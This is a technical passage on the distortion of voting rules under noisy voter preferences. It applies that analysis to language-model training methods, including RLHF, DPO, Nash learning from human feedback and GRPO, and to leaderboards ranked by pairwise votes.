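Noise does not stop similar candidates from splitting the vote. Suppose there are 100 candidates and β = 5. Of the voters, 98% have utility 0 for W and 1 for each of the other 99 candidates, while the remaining 2% have utility 1 for W and 0 for the others. Electing W gives an average utility of 0.02, while electing any other candidate would give 0.98, which is 49 times as much.

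W still wins when only first choices count. For its supporters, W has strength e⁵ ≈ 148 and the other 99 candidates have a combined strength of 99, so these voters rank W first 60% of the time. That gives W 1.2% of all first choices, while the other candidates share the rest almost equally and get just under 1% each. Each of them beats W head-to-head with 97% of the vote, so neither Copeland nor Borda elects W.

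For m of at least 4 and β of at least ln 4, plurality's distortion is at least about the smaller of e^β/2 − 1 and m/2 − 1. This bound is conservative. At β = 5, seven candidates are enough to make plurality's worst case worse than Copeland's. If 15% of voters support only W and the other 85% like all six rivals equally, W gets slightly more first choices than any rival, and the distortion is 5.7.

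However, plurality's distortion does not grow with m forever if β is fixed. With a million candidates and β = 5, W's supporters rank W first only 0.015% of the time, because the small strengths of the other 999,999 candidates add up to far more than W's 148. W still needs about one supporter in every 149 voters to win. However many candidates we add, the factor in this type of election never exceeds e⁵ ≈ 148.

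Alipour and Goyal prove that plurality's distortion is at most e^(2β)/β in all elections, which is about 4,400 at β = 5. So even plurality's bound does not depend on the number of candidates when β is fixed, but it is far worse than Copeland's or Borda's. At β = 10, plurality's distortion is at least 11,000 with enough candidates, compared with at most 10.0 for Copeland and Borda.

### Random dictator misses the compromise

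Random dictator can do badly when there is a compromise candidate, because it never elects a candidate whom no voter ranks first. Suppose there are 100 candidates and 99 equal groups of voters. Each group has utility 1 for its own favorite, 0.5 for a compromise candidate B, and 0 for the other 98. B's average utility is 0.5, and every other candidate's is about 0.01.

At β = 5, a voter's strengths are 148 for their favourite, 12.2 for B and 98 for the other candidates combined. The voter therefore ranks B first with probability 12.2/258.6, or 4.7%. Random dictator's expected average utility is

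0.047 × 0.5 + 0.953 × 0.0101 ≈ 0.033,

so B is about 15 times as good. In pairwise votes, B beats every rival with more than 91%, and Copeland and Borda elect B.

With exact votes and unit-sum utilities, random dictator's distortion is of order m^1.5. With noise, Alipour and Goyal prove an upper bound of m e^β, since every voter ranks the best candidate first with probability at least 1/(m e^β). They also prove a lower bound close to m, but they do so by letting β grow without limit. As voters become more accurate, they almost never rank their second choice first, so a compromise candidate who is the voters' second choice almost never wins.

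Growth with m does not require a large β, though. Suppose all voters have utility 1 for B and 0 for the rest. With 10,000 candidates and β = 5, each voter ranks B first only 1.5% of the time, because the 9,999 small chances of error add up. Random dictator's factor is then 68, and it grows in proportion to m. Plurality still elects B, because the mistaken votes are spread over so many rivals that each gets a much smaller share than B.

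### What vetoes add

Plurality veto solved the problem of vote splitting when votes were exact, and in the utility model it can be an improvement on plurality as well. Alipour and Goyal show that its distortion can still grow with m, but only logarithmically. It is at least β ln m / 6 under three conditions:

- m is at least 10.
- β is at most m/(3 ln m).
- β is at least 2 ln β + 2 ln ln m.

With 400 candidates, these conditions hold for β between about 7.8 and 22.2. They never hold at β = 5, but the election used to prove the bound still works at β = 5 with 100 candidates, so we can compare it with the others.

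Half the voters have utility 0 for B and 0.087 for every other candidate. The other half have utility 0.5 for B, 1 for four other candidates chosen at random for each voter, and 0 for the rest. B's average utility is 0.25, and each other candidate's is about 0.064.

B gets only 1.2% of first choices, because every voter who values B likes four other candidates more. But 2.3% of voters rank B last. Most of them belong to the first half, who only slightly prefer each rival to B. Over 99 rivals, these slight preferences make B more than four times as likely as the average candidate to be ranked last by a voter in that half. B therefore loses all its votes to vetoes, and a rival wins with a factor of 3.9. In pairwise votes, B beats every rival with 64% of the vote.

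Alipour and Goyal obtain the same lower bound for pruned plurality veto, which first removes candidates with very few first choices. All candidates in this construction get enough first choices to survive the pruning.

This result is weaker evidence against vetoes than the examples above are against plurality and random dictator. The lower bound β ln m / 6 exceeds Copeland's upper bound of about β only when ln m is above 6, which requires more than 400 candidates. With fewer candidates, the bounds allow plurality veto to have lower distortion than Copeland.

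The table compares the rules at β = 5 with 100 candidates. The middle column gives the factor in the elections described above, and the last column gives the proven upper bound. Alipour and Goyal prove no upper bound for plurality veto.

| Rule | Factor in an example election | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 3.3 | 5.07 |
| Borda | 3.3 | 5.07 |
| Plurality veto | 3.9 | – |
| Random dictator | 15 | 14,800 |
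| Plurality | 49 | 2,250 |

The upper bounds for random dictator and plurality are far above the distortion in any example here, so their exact distortion at these values is uncertain. The examples are enough to show that both rules have higher distortion than Copeland and Borda.

### Why rounded win rates cannot match the lottery

Maximal lotteries guarantees distortion of at most half of Copeland's bound, or about β/2 when β is large. A deterministic rule could do better than Copeland by using the size of each win. In the election with β = 20, B beat W by 60.8 to 39.2 while the other two votes were almost even, which suggests B is the better choice.

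Alipour and Goyal remove this clue by making all three wins equally large. The next election also has β = 20.

| Share of voters | Utility of B | Utility of Y | Utility of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.7% | 1 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| 90.4% | 0 | 0 | 0.0084 |

W beats Y, Y beats B and B beats W, each with 51% of the vote. B is 10.7 times as good as W.

Rotating the candidates' names around the cycle gives three versions of the election, all with the same rounded win rates. A deterministic rule that uses only those rates must therefore elect the same name in all three. Whichever name it elects, that candidate is in W's position in one of the versions, where the rule's factor is 10.7.

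A lottery avoids this by giving each candidate a probability of one third. Its expected utility is a third of the three candidates' total, so B's utility is only 1.7 times the lottery's.

As β grows, the best version of this construction gives a factor close to 5β/8. The bound applies to every deterministic rule that rounds win rates to some fixed precision, including Copeland, once β is large enough for that precision. Rounding matters because the last digits of exact win rates vary at random from one electorate to the next, and a deterministic rule could use them to randomize its choice.

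Nobody knows the best possible distortion for deterministic rules in this model. For rules that use rounded win rates, it lies between about 5β/8 and β when β is large. Rules that use full rankings might do better.

### Copeland or Borda

The two rules have the same upper bound here, and each has examples that come close to it when β is large. Alipour and Goyal therefore conclude that neither dominates the other in this model.

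Social choice theorists have long disagreed about whether Copeland or Borda is better. In a series of papers, Donald Saari defended Borda and Mathias Risse defended Copeland. If a candidate beats every rival, Copeland always elects that candidate, but Borda may not. Borda is the only rule that satisfies a well-known set of four axioms. One is consistency, which requires that two separate groups of voters who would each elect the same candidate also elect that candidate when they vote together.

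In the noisy metric model, Copeland's distortion stays bounded for any noise level θ above 1, while Borda's grows with the number of candidates m when θ is above 2. Someone who doesn't know which model fits their voters better therefore has a reason to choose Copeland.

Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024) had already found in *Metric Distortion under Probabilistic Voting* that noise in voting brings metric distortion results closer to conventional views of plurality, Copeland, random dictator and Borda. It is reassuring that two quite different models lead to the same conclusion.

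### Voters compare differences, distortion compares ratios

Alipour and Goyal criticize their own model because its voters choose by the difference between two utilities, while distortion is a ratio of total utilities.

Suppose every voter has utility 0.1 for B and 0.001 for W. B is then 100 times as good, yet W gets 38% of the vote at β = 5 because the utilities differ by only 0.099. If both utilities were 0.5 higher, the votes would be the same, but B would be only 1.2 times as good. Any voting rule must therefore treat the two cases alike, although electing W looks far more harmful in the first.

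The noisy metric model avoids this mismatch because its voters respond to the ratio of two distances, and distortion is also a ratio. But Alipour and Goyal point to a 1963 argument by the political scientist Donald Stokes that spatial models do not fit data on real electorates.

Plurality still does worse than Copeland and Borda if we measure the loss as a difference in average utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example with 100 candidates, plurality's winner has an average utility of 0.02 where 0.98 was possible, a loss of 0.96. At β = 5, the bound of 5.07 limits Copeland and Borda's loss to 0.80, and in the example where their factor was 3.3, the loss was 0.18.

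## Pairwise comparisons in the training of language models (2017 to 2026)

Developers of language models train them partly on pairwise comparisons, and the choice of training method is also a choice of voting rule. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. It can then continue any text, but its answers are often not the ones people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improves them in three steps:

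- People see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer.
- The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher.
- The developer trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) traces the standard form of this method to a 2017 paper by Christiano and coauthors.

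If we treat this training as an election, the voters are the people who compare answers, and the candidates are all possible answers to the prompt. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still too many sensible answers to list. A distortion bound that grows with the number of candidates is useless here, and nobody can name their favourite or least favourite of all possible answers. But people can easily compare two answers, and some pairwise rules have bounds that do not depend on the number of candidates.

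### Why RLHF follows Borda

The usual reward model assumes that a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the reward. This is a Bradley-Terry model with the same rewards for everyone. Gölz and colleagues describe the resulting reward as the utility of a "mythical user", since it may not match any real person's preferences.

Suppose for now that there are only a few answers, that we know every win rate, and that each answer can get any reward. The best fit is the one that makes the observed choices most likely. We can improve the fit by raising an answer's reward if the model predicts too few wins for it, or lowering the reward if it predicts too many. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its true average win rate, which is its Borda score. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted average, so ranking the answers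 by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

If A, B and C in the earlier three-candidate cycle are answers, and people compare each pair equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C.

| Comparison | True win rate | Win rate predicted from the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 48.3% |
| B over C | 70% | 58.3% |
| C over A | 55% | 43.3% |

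The averages are right, but each prediction is off by 11.7 points, and two of the three predicted majorities favor the wrong answer. No set of rewards can match all three majorities in a cycle, because rewards always put the answers in one order. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the comparisons as a weighted graph instead of turning them into scores.

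Without a penalty, RLHF trains the model to answer B every time, although 60% of people prefer A. With a penalty of weight λ, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ). If all three answers start out equally likely and λ is 1, the model answers B 38% of the time, A 35% and C 27%. At λ = 0.01, it answers B 99.9% of the time, even though B's reward is only 0.07 higher than A's, which comes from a difference of 2.5 points in average win rate.

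Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours answers that few people object to over answers with narrower but stronger support. Critics of the rule say this rewards bland answers.

They also report that many prominent developers collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. If every pair gets enough judgments, an answer's average win rate becomes the share of rivals it beats, so the fitted rewards follow Copeland instead of Borda. With three judges per pair, this change is far from complete. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a majority of three randomly chosen judges will prefer A only 65% of the time.

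### Direct preference optimization has the same optimum

Rafailov and coauthors proposed direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It has no separate reward model. Under RLHF, the best model multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. The reward therefore equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained probability to the starting probability, up to a constant that is the same for all answers. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model's probabilities to fit people's choices.

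The two methods solve the same fitting problem, written in different variables. Gölz and colleagues show that they produce the same model even when people disagree, as long as each answer's probability can take any value. DPO therefore also follows the Borda rule.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Munos and coauthors, mainly at Google DeepMind, developed Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes two answers and predicts what fraction of people would prefer the first. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to give each answer a single score.

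The goal is a language model whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other model. Maximal lotteries is a voting rule with the same goal for a lottery over candidates. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that the games for these two goals have the same solutions because their payoffs differ only in scale. The language model game uses the win rate, and maximal lotteries uses the margin, which is twice the win rate minus 1.

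This game cannot be solved by listing all answers, so Munos and coauthors approximate the solution. The model in training writes one answer, an opponent writes another, and the preference model's prediction is the reward. In one variant the opponent is a blend of the current and starting models, and in another it is a running average of the model's earlier versions.

The table shows what each method does with the cycle when there is no penalty.

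| Method | Voting rule | Answers in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Borda | B every time |
| DPO | Borda | B every time |
| RLHF on majority choices | Copeland | three-way tie |
| Nash learning | maximal lotteries | A 4/7, B 1/7, C 2/7 |

Nash learning is also less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people and three answers in a nearly symmetric cycle. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, RLHF always gives the first answer. If they make up 34%, 33% and 33%, it always gives the second. Between these two populations, Nash learning changes each answer's probability by at most two percentage points.

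They think the mixture better matches the diversity of human preferences. But a person who asks once still gets one answer, which may be the one they like least.

When there is no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, distortion is at most about β under RLHF, by Alipour and Goyal's bound for Borda, and about β/2 under Nash learning. The gap between the two methods can be much larger when the model has to stay close to its starting point.

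### Measuring the distance from the starting model

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. Moving all probability to a single answer gives a divergence of about 0.69 (ln 2) if that answer had probability 1/2, and about 6.9 if it had probability 1/1,000.

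Gölz and colleagues set a limit on the divergence and compare the trained model with the best model within the same limit. They explain that the limit has to be fixed in advance because, if the benchmark were the best model at least as close to the starting model as the trained one, a method that left the starting model unchanged would have a perfect distortion of 1.

Nash learning has the same distortion bound under any such limit. The proof for maximal lotteries relied on the lottery not losing to the best candidate on average. If the trained model and its opponents all have to stay within the limit, the trained model does not lose to the best model within that limit, and the rest of the proof is the same. At β = 5, the distortion is at most 2.53 for every starting model and every limit. The choice of pairs to compare doesn't affect this bound either, as long as people compare each pair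 enough times.

In practice, developers use a penalty on divergence rather than a fixed limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that a model trained with a penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its final divergence, so the bound applies to that model too.

### How RLHF can lose an exponential factor

RLHF has no such protection. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example, given below with β = 10, in which nearly everyone prefers an answer that the trained model cannot give.

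| Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.99955 |

The starting model answers X half the time, Y half the time and Z almost never. The divergence limit of 0.69 is enough to move nearly all probability to X or to Y, but not to make Z at all likely. The choice is therefore between X and Y. X is 220 times as good as Y, and 73% of people prefer it.

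Suppose almost every comparison that people see includes Z. Both X and Y nearly always lose to it, but not equally often:

- Y gets 0.050% of the vote against Z. The small group provides 0.045 points of this, because its members nearly always choose Y, and mistakes by everyone else provide the other 0.005.
- X gets 0.035% against Z. The small group is indifferent between the two and provides only 0.023 points. The others choose X by mistake slightly more often than Y, which adds 0.012.

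Y therefore has the higher Borda score and gets the higher reward, so RLHF moves nearly all probability to Y, the far worse answer. Nash learning uses the win rate between X and Y directly, so it chooses X.

The outcome depends on how often people compare each pair. If X, Y and Z come up equally often, X gets a higher reward than Y and RLHF chooses correctly. Y gets the higher reward only when Z comes up about 3,100 times as often as either of them. No single set of rewards fits all three win rates, so the fitted rewards are then accurate for the common pairs, which include Z, and wrong for the rare pair of X and Y, which is the one that matters for this starting model.

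With the paper's choice of group sizes, X is e^β/(10β) times as good as Y.

| β | X's utility divided by Y's | Bound for Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 220 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 21,800 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 2.4 million | 10.0 |

The factor for β = 5 is small partly because the paper uses group sizes that make the proof simple. If the small group has 2.3% of the people instead of 6.3%, X is 8.5 times as good as Y and RLHF can still choose Y.

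The example is also extreme because people see Z in almost every comparison, but the starting model has to be practically unable to produce it. Otherwise RLHF would use part of the allowed divergence to make Z more likely, which would raise average utility. By a rough calculation for β = 10, Z's starting probability must be around 10⁻⁶⁰ or lower for RLHF to lose a factor of 100.

Such a mismatch would not arise if people compared answers from the starting model itself. Gölz and colleagues do not determine RLHF's distortion in that case, but in the worst example they know of, RLHF loses only a factor of about β. Oko and coauthors, replying to the paper, dispute that RLHF must do as badly as its results suggest.

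### When the two answers are drawn together

So far, the two answers in a comparison have been independent draws from the same distribution. If one draw affects the other, RLHF's distortion is unbounded for any fixed β, even without a limit on the divergence.

Gölz and colleagues prove this with a long sequence of answers and three groups of equal size. These are the first four answers for β = 5.

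| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

Each new answer is worth nothing to the group that valued the previous one most. The other two groups each gain a little less than half of what that group loses. Two thirds of the people are better off, so the new answer wins narrowly, but average utility falls.

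If people almost always compare neighbours in the sequence, each answer gets a higher reward than the one before, so RLHF chooses the last. The last answer is half as good as the first when there are ten answers and a tenth as good when there are roughly 200. The ratio of the first answer's quality to the last's keeps growing as the sequence gets longer.

Comparing the tenth answer directly with the first would reveal the mistake, since only about a third of people prefer the tenth. RLHF gives that pair little weight because people rarely see it, whereas Nash learning weights every pair equally, so its bound still holds. Nash learning still needs enough comparisons of the rare pairs to estimate their win rates, and collecting them takes longer when most comparisons are between neighbouring answers.

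Munos and colleagues also point out that the reward a reward model gives an answer depends on the other answers in the training data. A preference model predicts the result of comparing two given answers, which in principle doesn't depend on what else people compared.

Near-duplicates can also skew the data. A language model may express the same answer in dozens of ways, and each version counts as a separate candidate. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives an answer less weight if many others are similar to it. The developer then has to decide how to measure similarity. Maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact copies, but near-copies can change the result, however small the differences.

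### Leaderboards

Websites that rank language models by popular vote have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site fits a single Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and ranks the language models by their fitted scores. Here the candidates are the language models, and a voter's utility for a model is how useful its answer to their prompt is.

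Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model can therefore be worse than another by a factor of about β. They are more worried about how Chatbot Arena chooses pairs, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

For example, let A, B and C in the cycle be three language models with the same win rates as before. In each of the last three rows of the table, one model takes part in 94% of the comparisons, half against each of the other two.

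| Model shown most often | Ranking |
|---|---|
| none | B, A, C |
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

Any of the three models can come first, although no voter has changed their mind. When one model takes part in nearly all comparisons, the ranking depends mostly on how the others do against it, so whichever model beats it comes first. C also rises from third to second just by appearing more often.

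Oversampling is harmless if the true win rates fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, because the fitted scores are then the same for any choice of pairs. How much oversampling skews a real leaderboard depends on how far the votes depart from that model. Gölz and colleagues do not measure this effect for Chatbot Arena.

A leaderboard has far fewer candidates than a prompt has possible answers, so its operators could estimate the win rate for every pair and apply Copeland or maximal lotteries. Apart from sampling error, the result of either rule doesn't depend on how often each pair is compared. Gölz and colleagues suggest both rules as alternatives but leave open whether these would rank models more accurately.

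### Ranking four to nine answers

Some developers ask labelers to rank several answers at once. Charikar, Tan and colleagues cite the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Labelers for that model ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.

According to Halpern and colleagues, developers often split such rankings into separate pairs before fitting the rewards. This discards the information about which judgments came from the same person. That information can help a voting rule in both the metric model and the utility model. If developers keep only the pairs, Gölz and colleagues' bound for Nash learning still holds but does not improve.

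A voting rule may also not need a full ranking. Charikar, Tan and colleagues' deterministic rule for small groups uses only each voter's favourite and least favourite, and they suggest that developers could ask for just these two choices, which would be less tiring for the people judging the answers. Finding the best and worst of nine answers takes at most 12 comparisons, while sorting all nine can take 19.

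The guarantee applies to the metric model with exact votes, and nobody has shown a similar gain for noisy votes in the utility model. The amount by which the distortion bound exceeds 3 shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the group size, so halving this excess requires groups about 16 times as large. The bound therefore guarantees little for groups of nine.

### Training on groups of scored answers

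*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) analyses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO then compares each answer with the group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

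With two answers per group, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between them. The objective is then the same as in Nash learning, apart from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With very large groups, the size of the difference matters, relative to how much rewards vary for that question.

This does not turn a standard reward model into maximal lotteries. If every answer has one fixed reward, the comparisons between answers can't form a cycle, and any error in the rewards remains. The similarity to Nash learning matters only if the comparisons come from people or a preference model.

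The reward may also not depend on preferences. Vojnovic and Yun give the example of a program that checks whether an answer is correct. When a mathematics problem has one right answer, there are no conflicting preferences to aggregate, so distortion is not a concern. Distortion still matters for questions of tone, taste and values, where developers have to rely on human judgment.

### One reward model for all prompts

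All these distortion bounds treat each prompt as a separate election. Gölz and colleagues assume that training can give the model the best mix of answers for every prompt independently, and that the win rates for each prompt are known. In practice, people compare only a few answers to each prompt, and most prompts never appear in the data, so the reward or preference model has to predict the missing win rates.

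According to Halpern and colleagues, a model trained on pairwise comparisons has to generalize to answers nobody has compared, prompts nobody has tried, and users who took no part in the comparisons. Only a small group of evaluators compares answers, so even perfect aggregation of their preferences could suit the users badly.

When a reward model has to predict unseen comparisons, its ranking can also differ from Borda's. Suppose the reward can depend only on an answer's length. If people prefer the longer answer in most pairs, the fitted reward rises with length. The model then gives the longer answer a higher reward even in a pair where everyone prefers the shorter one. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, Borda always ranks that candidate higher.

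Real reward models use far more than length, but Halpern and colleagues report similar failures for them. Ge and coauthors proved that when a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, almost any standard way of fitting it can produce a reward that contradicts a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy extended this to more flexible reward models. These failures happen because each weight affects many comparisons, so the best overall fit may get a few of them wrong.

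Nash learning does not rely on a single score for each answer, but it still has to generalize to pairs of answers that people have not compared. Its distortion bound assumes accurate win rates, and a preference model can get these wrong when its training data contains no similar pair. The comparison between its worst case and that of methods using a single score is therefore strongest when people have judged many answers to the same prompt.

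### Average utility and the people it leaves out

Distortion measures the loss in average utility, so a method with low distortion can still serve some people poorly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) covers several other goals, such as limiting harm or giving people no reason to misreport their preferences, and treats each as an optimization over the same set of possible outcomes.

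A language model also doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If half the users value only answer A and the other half only answer B, any fixed mixture of the two has an average utility of 1/2. Giving each user the answer they value raises the average to 1. A user's settings or earlier conversations may indicate which answer that is.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to users who may belong to several groups at once, such as parents and people over 60. The method keeps a separate lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mix of their groups' lotteries. After each comparison, it updates the lottery of every group that person belongs to.

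The method achieves the same distortion bound as Nash learning, but for every group at once, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The number of comparisons it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but also depends on the size of the smallest group. If a group's members nearly agree on the best answer, the group's distortion is close to 1.

The paper also tests the method on human ratings. In the Great American Coffee Taste Test, 3,369 people rated the same four coffees. Brodkey and coauthors treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They trained each method on these comparisons and measured average utility from the ratings of people left out of the training data. They looked at six overlapping groups, including all participants and groups based on age, gender and coffee expertise.

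The table shows the distortion for whichever group fared worst. The second column is from a similar test in which a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played different personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lotteries for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

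Nash learning raised average utility across all coffee drinkers, but several groups would have done better with a coffee picked at random. Its worst result was still far better than the theoretical worst case. Apart from random tie-breaking, the comparisons in these tests followed the ratings exactly, so β was infinite and the theory gave no upper bound on distortion. When Brodkey and colleagues added noise with β = 4, Nash learning's distortion in the coffee test was 1.27, compared with a theoretical bound of 2.07 for the whole population.

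The tests provide little evidence about how RLHF compares with Nash learning, because they do not include RLHF. People rated only coffee, a language model rated the written answers, and the comparisons in both cases were simulated. Choosing among four coffees is also much easier than choosing among open-ended answers to a prompt. Munos and coauthors did train real language models to summarize texts with both methods, but a third model, PaLM 2 Large, judged which summaries were better. Such a test measures how often one method's answers are preferred, but not how much anyone gains from them.
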